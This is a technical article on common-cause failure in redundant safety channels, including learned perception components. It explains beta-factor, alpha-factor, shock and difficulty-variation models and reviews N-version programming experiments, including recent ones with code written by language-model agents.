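# Common-cause failure analysis for redundant learned components

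## Redundant channels and shared causes of failure

Redundancy means giving a system more parts than its task needs, so it keeps working when one fails. Reactor protection systems, chemical plants, aircraft and automated vehicles all rely on it. The extra parts help much less if one event can disable several at once. Common-cause failure analysis is the branch of reliability engineering that looks for such events and estimates how often they happen. The nuclear industry led this work from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 onwards, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Almost every standard on functional safety (the safety of electrical, electronic and software systems that must work correctly to prevent harm) now requires designers to consider common-cause failures.

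When redundant systems fail together, the consequences can be large. In the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems they were meant to replace (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*). Most of the theory of common-cause failure was developed for valves, relays and pressure sensors. Designers now also use machine-learning models as some of the redundant components, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, and it is not obvious how much of the theory applies to them.

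### Channels, demands and voting

A channel is one of several parallel parts, each able to perform the same safety function. In a chemical plant, a channel might consist of a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a shut-off valve. In a car, it might be a camera and the computer and software that use its images to decide when to brake. A learned channel is one whose output depends on a model trained on data.

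A demand is an occasion when the safety function must work. A plant's shutdown system may face one every few years. For a perception channel, a demand is one input or encounter, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and there may be many in a day. The probability of failure on demand is the probability that the channel fails when a demand arrives. For a learned channel, this figure is of little use without the demand profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands met in use. A pedestrian detector may rarely fail at noon but often fail at night, so its overall probability of failure depends on what share of its demands occur at night.

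Two arrangements of channels are common in the field. A one-out-of-two system needs only one working channel, so it fails only when both fail. The drawback is false alarms, since either channel can trigger the safety function by itself. *The Hidden Gem of IEC 61508* (Schepers, Schwarzer et al., 2025) gives the example of two temperature sensors whose readings drift apart. The readings don't show which sensor is wrong, so the system has to go to its safe state whenever either sensor indicates that it should. A two-out-of-three system avoids many of these false alarms by majority vote. A single faulty channel can neither trigger the safety function nor block it, but the system fails if any two channels fail.

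An unnecessary shutdown at a plant mostly reduces production, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, so vehicle designers cannot treat false alarms as harmless.

### Kinds of dependent failure

Two failures A and B are statistically independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so that knowing one has occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Otherwise they are dependent. Dependence can be negative, as with two machines that heat or shake each other, an example Rausand describes in *Common Cause Failures*. While one machine is down for repair, the other runs in easier conditions and is less likely to fail. Safety analysts worry mostly about positive dependence, where P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B).

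Suppose a car has two forward cameras, each with its own computer and neural network, and either system can trigger emergency braking. A pedestrian steps off the kerb.

If a low sun shines into both lenses and both networks miss the pedestrian, that is a common-cause failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines this as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single event or root cause. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another's. This would happen if the first camera developed a fault and flooded the data link with corrupt frames, which overloaded the second camera's computer until it dropped its own images. The two types can be told apart by considering what would happen without the first camera. Removing it would prevent the overload but would not stop the sun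 from blinding the second camera.

Cascading and common-cause failures can overlap. ISO notes that a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common-cause failure, as would happen if the flood of corrupt frames overloaded two more computers at once.

Common-mode failure is the special case of common-cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. If glare causes both networks to report an empty road, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. If it causes one to report an empty road and the other a phantom obstacle, the cause is still shared, but the outputs disagree and the car brakes. ISO gives the example of two temperature sensors in a system that treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. The system doesn't detect an error that moves both readings together. Bloomfield and colleagues cite studies from the late 1990s on networks for character recognition, in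 which the benefit of using different networks depended on both whether their errors coincided and whether those errors were identical.

All of these differ from coincident failure, which is the failure of two or more channels on the same demand for any reason. Two channels with unrelated weaknesses will sometimes fail together by chance. Joint failures counted in a test are therefore coincident failures, and attributing any of them to a common cause requires a further argument.

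Rausand and Lundteigen report that after almost five decades of analysis there is still no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure. Existing definitions differ partly on timing. The Nuclear Energy Agency's definition covers faults that exist simultaneously or within a short interval, while IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO's vehicle standard derives, refers to concurrent failures that lead to system failure. This difference matters in practice for hardware. Rausand gives the example of rising humidity in a room, which may disable several gas detectors weeks apart. A failed detector may stay failed until somebody tests it. A network that misses a pedestrian in glare will usually work again a moment later, so the natural window for learned channels is a single demand.

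### Cause and coupling factor

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items were affected. In the glare example, the root cause is sunlight on the lens, and the coupling factor is that both channels use the same kind of sensor and point the same way.

Separating the cause from the coupling is useful because it gives designers two places to intervene. A better sunshade acts on the cause and would help even a car with one camera. Replacing one camera with a radar removes the coupling but leaves the cause in place. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in outward-looking sensors, describes this case, in which direct sunlight blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring range.

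To identify coupling factors, analysts look for similarities between redundant channels. In hardware, these usually include the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. For example, two pressure sensors on one pipe may both fail because their shared connection clogs with solids or because the same technician miscalibrates them.

Different types of sensor can still fail together for reasons that an inventory of sensors would miss. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) may both fail to recognise the same stationary object, even though they work on different physical principles, because the algorithms sometimes struggle to separate static objects from the background. Other faults that an inventory would miss arise between the sensor and the point where the vehicle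 combines its data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists frozen or delayed frames, and calibration errors that shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor appears to work normally.

### What a small shared part does to the numbers

Let q_cc be the probability that a common cause defeats both channels on a demand, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each fails for its own reasons when no common cause has struck. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, uses these quantities to show how a small common-cause contribution can dominate. Since the remaining failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail is

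q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂.

If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and all failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If instead 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that fail both, those shared causes produce 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 joint failures per million demands. Independent failures that coincide add about 0.9. The second channel then makes the system about 20 times safer than a single channel, instead of 1,000 times safer.

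This share is called the beta factor. Assuming that a shared cause always makes every channel fail, the same calculation for other beta factors gives the following results.

| Share of each channel's failures that is common to all | One-out-of-two: system failures per million demands | Two-out-of-three: system failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 11.0 | 12.9 |
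| 5% | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| 10% | 100.8 | 102.4 |

If just one channel failure in a thousand has a shared cause, the failure probability of the one-out-of-two system doubles. The more reliable the channels are, the smaller the share needed to double it. At a share of 5%, the choice of voting arrangement hardly matters, and neither does reducing independent failures, because eliminating them altogether would only lower the one-out-of-two figure from 50.9 to 50.

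This is a problem for anyone who wants to use redundancy to reduce testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million demands takes about 3 million test demands without a failure. Showing that each of two channels fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 per channel. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines this kind of reduction for automated driving, by splitting a target for the whole system into targets for its redundant channels, and requires an analysis of independence before anyone relies on it. ISO similarly requires redundant elements to have "sufficient independence" before they can be given a less stringent integrity level than a single element would need. In the 5% example, a team that tested the channels separately and multiplied the results would have claimed a failure probability about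 fifty times too low.

### How a learned channel is made, and what two may share

For a learned channel, the search for similarities has to start long before installation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) traces failures to data, models, tools and operating environments, and to the people and organisations around them. The table covers a typical perception channel from its first data to its use on the road.

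| Stage | What happens | How two channels may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Engineers collect examples, such as road images | Both use the same recordings, with the same kinds of scene missing |
| Labels | Annotators mark the correct answer on each example | The same annotators, or the same written rules for doubtful cases |
| Pretrained backbone | The team takes a network that someone trained earlier on broad data | Both start from the same published network, and so from its training data too |
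| Fine-tuning | The team trains the backbone further on its own labelled examples | The same training code, settings and objective |
| Compilation | A compiler translates the model into instructions for the target chip, often at reduced numerical precision | The same compiler or the same reduction in precision |
| Runtime | A software library executes the compiled model | The same library, driver or type of processor |
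| Sensor input | A camera, radar or lidar supplies the data for each demand | One sensor feeding both, or separate sensors in the same weather and light |

Each entry in the last column is a coupling factor, and it does harm only when a cause of failure acts through it. A shared labelling rule, for example, does harm only if the rule is wrong. If it requires annotators to ignore people who are partly hidden behind parked cars, both networks may learn to ignore those people too, however different their cameras are.

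The extreme case is two copies of one trained model. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran (2020) treats a pair of identical classifiers with the same training data as a way to confirm that a calculation ran correctly, and turns to diversity to address common-mode and other systematic failures. If an electrical fault corrupts one computer, the copies disagree, which reveals the fault. But if the model is wrong about an input that both copies receive, they return the same wrong answer, so the second copy gives no protection.

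Most real pairs share some stages but not others, and there is evidence that partial sharing matters. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found highly correlated errors in similar algorithms trained on the same dataset, and related performance in models fine-tuned from the same backbone, particularly where the fine-tuning datasets were alike. Research on automated decisions about people calls the general idea the component-sharing hypothesis. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that organisations which adopt the same pretrained model or training data will tend to exclude the same individuals. In road perception, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports that low error correlation does not hold in general for simple networks that process the same sensor's data. That result does not carry over directly to a camera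 paired with a radar, but the paper warns against assuming independence there too.

The failures that redundant channels share can also change after release. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified communication sessions as clean or as attacks, and its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%. Yet the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. If a camera network had been correctly handling cases that a lidar channel got wrong, a similar update could make both channels fail on the same cases, even as every average score improved. The project did not test that possibility but found no reason to rule it out.

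### Two questions about learned channels

Hardware engineers use models to quantify the share of failures that have a common cause, and defences to reduce it. The main defences are separation, which keeps channels apart so that a cause reaches only one, and diversity, which makes channels differ so that one cause does not fail them all. Both grew out of experience with parts that break and stay broken until someone repairs them. A trained model, which does not wear out, is wrong about certain inputs from its first day in service and tends to be wrong again whenever similar inputs return.

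It is therefore unclear whether the hardware models have a definite meaning for learned channels and, if they do, what evidence could be used to estimate the number. It is also unclear whether separation and diversity still protect a system whose channels may have learned the same mistake before installation.

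## The beta-factor model and its relatives

The beta-factor model describes the dependence between channels with a single number. Karl Fleming of General Atomics proposed it in 1974 for the safety systems of nuclear plants. It is still the most widely used model of common-cause failure in the nuclear, railway and process industries, according to *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026). Later models mostly relax either the assumption that a shared cause fails every channel or the assumption that all channels share the same causes.

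### Deriving the model

Let Q be the probability that a channel fails on a demand. The model attributes a share β of Q to causes that fail every channel, so a shared cause strikes with probability βQ. The remaining (1 − β)Q comes from causes that affect one channel only. A one-out-of-two system fails if a shared cause strikes or if both channels fail separately on the same demand:

P(system fails) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

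The sum leaves out a correction for overlap, which is negligible unless Q is large. Fleming wrote the model in failures per hour instead of failures per demand, but the split is the same. Rausand points out that β is also the conditional probability that the cause was shared, given that one channel has failed.

The shared term is proportional to Q and the independent term to Q², so the independent term shrinks much faster as the channels improve. The figures below use a β of 5%, as in the earlier example.

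| Each channel fails once in | Shared failures per million demands | Independent failures that coincide, per million | Times safer than one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demands | 5,000 | 9,025 | 7.1 |
| 100 demands | 500 | 90 | 16.9 |
| 1,000 demands | 50 | 0.9 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 demands | 5 | 0.009 | 20.0 |

The two terms are about equal when β equals Q. However reliable the channels are, adding the second channel reduces the probability of system failure by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) reports that β is usually 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant hardware. Shared causes therefore account for most system failures once the channels are fairly reliable. A network that misses one object in ten belongs in the top row, where most system failures still happen because both channels fail independently at the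 same time.

Rausand criticises the model for holding Q fixed when β changes. Suppose a channel fails 1,000 times per million demands and β is 10%, so that 100 of the failures are shared. A sunshade then prevents half of the shared failures. The channel now fails 950 times per million demands, and β is 5.3%. An analyst who lowers β to 5% but leaves Q unchanged is counting the 50 prevented failures as independent ones. The C-factor model of 1984 avoids this by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so that preventing a shared failure lowers the total.

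β can also rise when nothing has got worse. If better training had instead removed 500 of the 900 independent failures, β would have doubled to 20%, although the channels would fail together slightly less often than before.

### When some channels fail but not all

The beta-factor model assumes that every failure affects either one channel or all of them, so it can't represent a shared cause that defeats only two of three channels. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (2023), Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat identified 20 models in the family that Fleming started. They conclude that Fleming's original model works well for low redundancy, such as one-out-of-two, but predicts lower reliability than experience shows for systems with more channels.

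The multiple Greek letter model of 1983 adds a parameter for each channel beyond the second. β becomes the probability that a failed channel shares the cause of its failure with at least one other channel. γ is the probability that a failure shared by at least two channels also affects a third. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta-factor model.

Mosleh and Siu's alpha-factor model of 1987 counts failure events instead of failed channels. α₁ is the fraction of events in which exactly one channel fails, α₂ the fraction in which exactly two fail, and so on. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) sets out techniques of this kind for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly explain in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (2013) that the model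 is useful in practice because analysts usually have plenty of data on single components and very little on joint failures. Analysts can estimate Q from the single-component data and the alphas from the joint-failure data.

Take three similar channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. Their records contain 100 failure events, of which 90 involved one channel, 8 involved two and 2 involved all three. The alphas are therefore 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Let Q₁ be the probability that one particular channel fails alone, Q₂ that one particular pair fails together while the third channel works, and Q₃ that all three fail together. For three channels, the formula in Troffaes and colleagues reduces to

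Q₁ = α₁Q/A, Q₂ = α₂Q/A and Q₃ = 3α₃Q/A, where A = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ = 1.12.

This gives Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ of about 804, 71 and 54 per million demands. Each channel belongs to two pairs, so its total is Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃, which again equals 1,000 per million.

An analyst applying the beta-factor model to the same records must first decide which failures count as shared. Of the 112 channel failures in the 100 events, 22 happened alongside another channel's failure, so β is 19.6%. Lagos and Ávila instead use a pairwise beta, the share of a channel's failures that occur in events where one particular other channel also fails, which is 12.5% here.

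| Model | One-out-of-three: system failures per million demands | Two-out-of-three: system failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor, β = 19.6% | 196.4 | 198.4 |
| Beta factor, pairwise β = 12.5% | 125.0 | 127.3 |
| Alpha factor | 53.8 | 269.8 |

A one-out-of-three system fails only when all three channels do. For that system, the 19.6% beta overstates the failure probability more than threefold, because it treats every double failure as a triple one. For the two-out-of-three system, it understates the failure probability by about a quarter. Each of the eight double failures would have defeated the majority vote, but the model counts their 16 channel failures as only about five triple events. Engineers often call the beta-factor model conservative, but whether it is depends on the voting arrangement. The multiple Greek letter model, with β at 22/112 and γ at 6/22, gives the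 same results as the alpha factors because its parameters contain the same information.

Estimating the extra parameters requires data on rare events. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a system of four components with 36 recorded failure events, 35 of them single and one double. No event involved all four components, so the estimate of α₄ depends almost entirely on the analyst's prior assumptions. One reasonable prior gives 0.001 and another gives 0.025. They call this variation "somewhat alarming" and recommend reporting a range.

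### Shocks

The binomial failure rate model represents common-cause failures through the shocks that cause them. Channels have their own independent failures, but occasionally a shock hits all of them. Each channel then fails with probability p, independently of the others. If p is 1, every shock is lethal and the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

Low sun can be the shock. Suppose it shines into two cameras on one demand in 1,000, and each camera's network then independently misses the pedestrian with probability 0.3. Glare causes 300 failures per million demands in each channel, but both channels fail together on 0.001 × 0.3², or 90 per million. A third channel of the same kind would reduce simultaneous failures of all channels to 27 per million. The beta-factor model would predict no improvement from the third channel, because in that model a shared cause always makes every channel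 fail.

Data on pairs of channels cannot determine how many channels a shock disables in a larger group. Lagos and Ávila adjusted six failure models to have the same pairwise beta. In systems of 30 components with a pairwise beta of 5%, the average number of components lost at the first failure ranged from 1.05 in the lethal-shock model to 1.91 in the binomial model. With a pairwise beta of 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15.

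Atwood's version of the model allows both lethal and non-lethal shocks. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) adapts it to a control system like those in nuclear plants, by directing the non-lethal shocks at particular parts of the system and distinguishing shocks of different origin. The same approach would treat glare as a shock that affects the cameras but not the radar.

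### Channels that belong to several groups

Kančev and Čepin's modified beta-factor model of 2012 lets a channel belong to several groups at once, one for each coupling factor. Each group has its own beta, and the independent part of a channel's failure probability is what remains:

(1 − β₁ − β₂ − …)Q

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, applied the method to a digital system that shuts down a reactor. The system has four divisions of two identical processors each. All eight processors run the same software, so they form one group. The two in each division also share a location, and their inputs may differ from those in other divisions, so each pair forms another group. For software failures, the beta is 0.429 for the group of eight and 0.568 for each pair. Together these account for 99.7% of a processor's software failures, leaving 0.3%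 independent.

Those values came from a scoring table, not from observed failures. The method also requires the betas of all the groups that contain a given channel to add up to no more than 1. If the analysts had found a third coupling factor and given it a beta of even 1%, the independent part would have become negative. Two learned channels may share something at every stage from data collection to runtime, so an analyst who scores each stage separately could easily exceed the limit.

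Groups are still useful for such channels because they show which pairs are most likely to fail together. In an invented example, three channels, A, B and C, each fail 1,000 times per million demands. A and B are camera networks built on the same pretrained backbone, which accounts for 8% of each one's failures. B and C run on the same software library, which accounts for 1%. All three learned from labels made under the same rules, which account for 2%. A and B then fail together on about 101 demands per million, B and C on about 31, and A and C on about 21. A designer limited to two channels should therefore choose A and C, but a single beta for the whole set would not show this.

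### The assumptions and a trained model

Analysts who use these models generally assume that the channels are alike, that failure rates are constant, that failures are events in time, and that operating records can supply the parameters.

Similarity is the easiest assumption to check. Rausand describes it as complete symmetry, meaning that every channel has the same failure rate and every combination of a given number of failures is equally likely. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights nearly meet this condition, but a camera network and a radar network don't. The three channels above also violate it, even though their failure probabilities are equal. Troffaes and colleagues note that analysts can relax the assumption, but that the formulas then become much more complicated. The modified beta-factor model partly relaxes it by letting channels belong to different groups.

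A constant failure rate is a reasonable approximation for a relay in the middle of its life, but a trained model's failure rate depends on the demand profile. Suppose each camera network in the glare example also fails 700 times per million from unrelated causes, for a total of 1,000. The pairwise beta is then 90 in 1,000, or 9%. If low winter sun makes glare five times as common, each network fails about 2,200 times per million and both fail about 450 times, so the pairwise beta rises to 20% even though the networks and their behaviour in glare haven't changed.

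The assumption that failures are events in time causes a less obvious problem. Troffaes and colleagues assume that failures arrive at random moments and that repair is immediate. Independent components then never fail at exactly the same instant, so any simultaneous failure must have a shared cause. This does not hold when failures are counted per demand, because independent components can fail on the same demand by chance. Two independent networks that each miss one object in ten will both miss the same object on 1% of demands. A tenth of each network's failures therefore coincide with a failure of the other, and an analyst who counted every coincidence as a common-cause failure would report a beta of 10% for two networks with no shared cause.

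Models of joint failure need not include time, however. Rausand estimates the probability that k particular channels fail together by dividing the number of k-fold failures by the number of demands and by the number of ways to choose k channels. If a million test inputs produced 214 double failures among three networks, each pair's estimate would be 214 / (3 × 1,000,000), or about 71 per million. Persistence is harder to model because a trained network tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs, so a thousand frames of one stationary lorry are closer to a single trial than to a thousand.

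Operating records suit equipment that stays the same for decades. Fleming took his beta from experience with nuclear plants, but a developer may retrain a network every few months, after which the old records describe a model no longer in use. Bloomfield and colleagues' retrained network shows how little analysts might learn from such records about individual cases. However, developers of learned channels can use recorded data to run two channels on a million demands in an afternoon, which hardware analysts can seldom do. This gives developers more joint failures to study, but the recordings must resemble the demands that the system will meet in use.

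### Which models suit learned channels

The beta-factor model is still useful for summarizing joint failures of two channels under one stated demand profile. The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models work better for three or more channels, provided that the analyst counts joint failures per demand and allows for those that would occur by chance. All three models are sound ways to record joint failures, but they don't explain why the channels fail together, so they give little help in predicting what will happen when the weather, the software or one of the channels changes.

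Shock models and overlapping groups are more promising because their parameters correspond to things that developers can identify or measure. To combine the two approaches, let sₖ be the share of demands on which a shared condition k, such as glare or heavy rain, occurs, and let pₖ and rₖ be the probabilities that the two channels fail when it does. If the conditions don't overlap, the probability of a joint failure from these causes is the sum of sₖ × pₖ × rₖ. Vehicle logs can supply sₖ, and tests in each condition can supply pₖ and rₖ. The two channels can be of different types. If glare affects one demand in 1,000, two camera networks that each fail in 30% of those cases fail together on 90 demands per million. Replacing one of them with a radar that fails in 0.1% of the same cases reduces this to 0.3 per million. A change of season alters sₖ but doesn't invalidate the test results.

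A shared backbone or labelling rule fits this scheme less well, since it is present on every demand rather than occurring at a particular moment. The corresponding shock is the arrival of an input on which the backbone or rule leads to errors, such as a person partly hidden behind a parked car. If developers can't describe those inputs in advance, they can't estimate sₖ from logs. Rausand's approach is useful here because it explicitly models the causes analysts can name, as separate events, and covers the rest with an implicit model such as a beta factor, though the rest may be large for learned channels.

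The shock calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently once the condition has occurred. That may be optimistic, because some demands with glare are much harder than others. Suppose the sun is directly behind the pedestrian in 30% of glare cases, and both camera networks always fail in those cases and never in the rest. Each network still fails in 30% of glare cases, but they now fail together 300 times per million instead of 90. An analyst can treat sun behind the pedestrian as a separate condition, then look for hard and easy cases within it. If the analyst keeps dividing conditions this way, every demand eventually has its own failure probability.

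## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

The idea that every demand has its own failure probability comes from work on software in the 1980s. Engineers were trying out N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs, called versions, to one specification, and the system votes on their outputs. Supporters expected the teams to make different mistakes, so that the versions would fail independently and engineers could multiply their failure probabilities. By 1986 the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

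### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to take up to 100 radar points, determine which of 15 geometric conditions held, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Every program got a different set of cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

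The researchers then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs with those of a reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. The versions were still reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed.

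Some versions from different universities failed on the same cases. One version from California failed on 97 cases, and one from Virginia failed on 94 of them. The overlap expected by chance was 0.2 cases.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180. One affected version failed on 231 cases and another on 37, all among those 231. But versions with the same fault did not always fail on the same cases. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. Each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but this fault made versions fail together on only eight cases.

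Bishop (1995) recounts in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that critics objected to the use of students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of their critics of misstating what they had done. The version by the experiment's most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults, which counts against the objection to students. A more serious limit is that the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long and all solved the same problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

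### Eckhardt and Lee's model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, published a year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why such a result was likely. They imagined a population of programmers who could all write to the same specification. For each demand x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of these programmers whose programs would fail on x. It is therefore also the probability that a version drawn at random from the development process fails on x.

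Consider one particular demand x. Two teams work independently, so both of their versions fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Now let x vary according to the demand profile, and write E for the average over that profile. A single version fails with probability E[θ], and both versions fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

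P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, independently developed versions fail together more often than independence would predict, even if the teams copied nothing from each other and used different tools. One version's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

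Suppose that a development process produces pedestrian detectors, and that pedestrians come in three classes.

| Pedestrian | Share of demands | θ | One version fails, per million demands | Two versions both fail, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full view | 90% | 0.0001 | 90 | 0.009 |
| Partly hidden | 9% | 0.004 | 360 | 1.44 |
| Mostly hidden | 1% | 0.055 | 550 | 30.25 |
| All | 100% | 0.001 on average | 1,000 | 31.7 |

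Independent failures would coincide once per million demands, and the variance of θ adds another 30.7 coincident failures per million. Demands with a mostly hidden pedestrian make up 1% of the total but account for 95% of the joint failures. A third version would reduce simultaneous failures of all versions to 1.7 per million, whereas the beta-factor model would predict no improvement. Each further version reduces simultaneous failures by a smaller factor, approaching 18 (1/0.055), because the remaining failures are increasingly confined to the hardest class.

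A majority vote is more likely to fail than a single version on inputs that most versions get wrong. At least two of three versions fail on x with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³, which is greater than θ(x) when θ(x) is between one half and 1.

Knight and Leveson's published counts are enough to estimate both terms in the formula. A version picked at random fails on about 702 cases per million. Across the 351 possible pairs, both versions fail on an average of 13 cases per million. The square of the average failure probability accounts for only 0.5 of those 13, and variation in difficulty accounts for the rest. Adding a second version therefore makes the system about 54 times less likely to fail. This is within the range Bloomfield and colleagues give for diverse software, an average improvement of one or two orders of magnitude.

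Difficulty can vary between inputs even if the teams make unrelated mistakes. Bishop describes programs whose output is true if any one of several internal conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error reaches the output only when all the others are false, so unrelated errors in two programs tend to show up on the same inputs. The launch interceptor problem contains many such combinations. Bishop reports that they could raise coincident failures to ten or a hundred times the rate expected if failures were independent, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. A braking system that stops for any object ahead has the same structure. If a network overlooks a pedestrian, the system still brakes when a car is also in the way, so two networks' unrelated errors matter only when the pedestrian is alone.

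### Littlewood and Miller's extension

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one process. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller allowed each version to come from a different one, with its own programming language, algorithms or methods. Each process then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the same derivation gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

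Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the demands that are hard for process A are easy for process B, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. This could happen in the pedestrian example if process B trained almost entirely on hidden pedestrians and therefore did worst on those in full view.

| Pedestrian | Share of demands | θ_A | θ_B | A and B both fail, per million demands |
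|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full view | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.099 |
| Partly hidden | 9% | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| Mostly hidden | 1% | 0.055 | 0.0001 | 0.055 |
| All | 100% | 0.001 on average | 0.001 on average | 0.19 |

Each version still fails 1,000 times per million, but the pair fails about a fifth as often as independent versions would. A complete reversal like this is contrived, but a milder difference would also help. If θ_B were 0.001 for every class, the covariance would be zero and the versions would fail independently, no matter how much θ_A varied across classes.

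Negative dependence does occur in real programs. Bishop describes an experiment on reactor protection software in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0. Likewise, a network that only misses pedestrians and one that only falsely detects them would never be wrong about the same image. This would do little for a one-out-of-two braking system, though, because only missed pedestrians can keep the system from braking when it should.

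The formula also implies that a mixed pair's probability of failing together is at most the average of the probabilities for an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. A mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs.

### Versions written by language models

N-version programming stayed rare because writing everything several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and three studies from 2026 examined whether those versions fail independently. The programs in these studies are ordinary code, not learned channels, but trained models wrote them, so they show what can happen when a learned process produces the versions.

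*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200-case test. Of these 48 versions, 27 never failed in a million cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of those cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

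The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these, both versions failed on exactly the same cases. That count is possible only if 16 versions share one pattern of failures and two others share another. The matching pairs include programs in different languages and from different agent systems.

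Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, one version produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and the other two versions in a group can nearly always outvote it. Without that version, the single-version average would have been 173.

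Voting would have helped the students' programs much more than the agents'. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a random group of three student programs would have failed on about 37 cases per million, down from 702 for a single version. This is a 19-fold improvement, compared with threefold for the agents. The agents' programs were more reliable individually, but far more of them contained the same mistake. Overlap in the models' training data is a plausible explanation, though the experiment was not designed to isolate it.

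Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs of imperfect solutions failed together significantly more often than chance, compared with 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. The researchers calculated chance as if the tests within each group were equally difficult, so some of this excess is what Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts whenever tests vary in difficulty.

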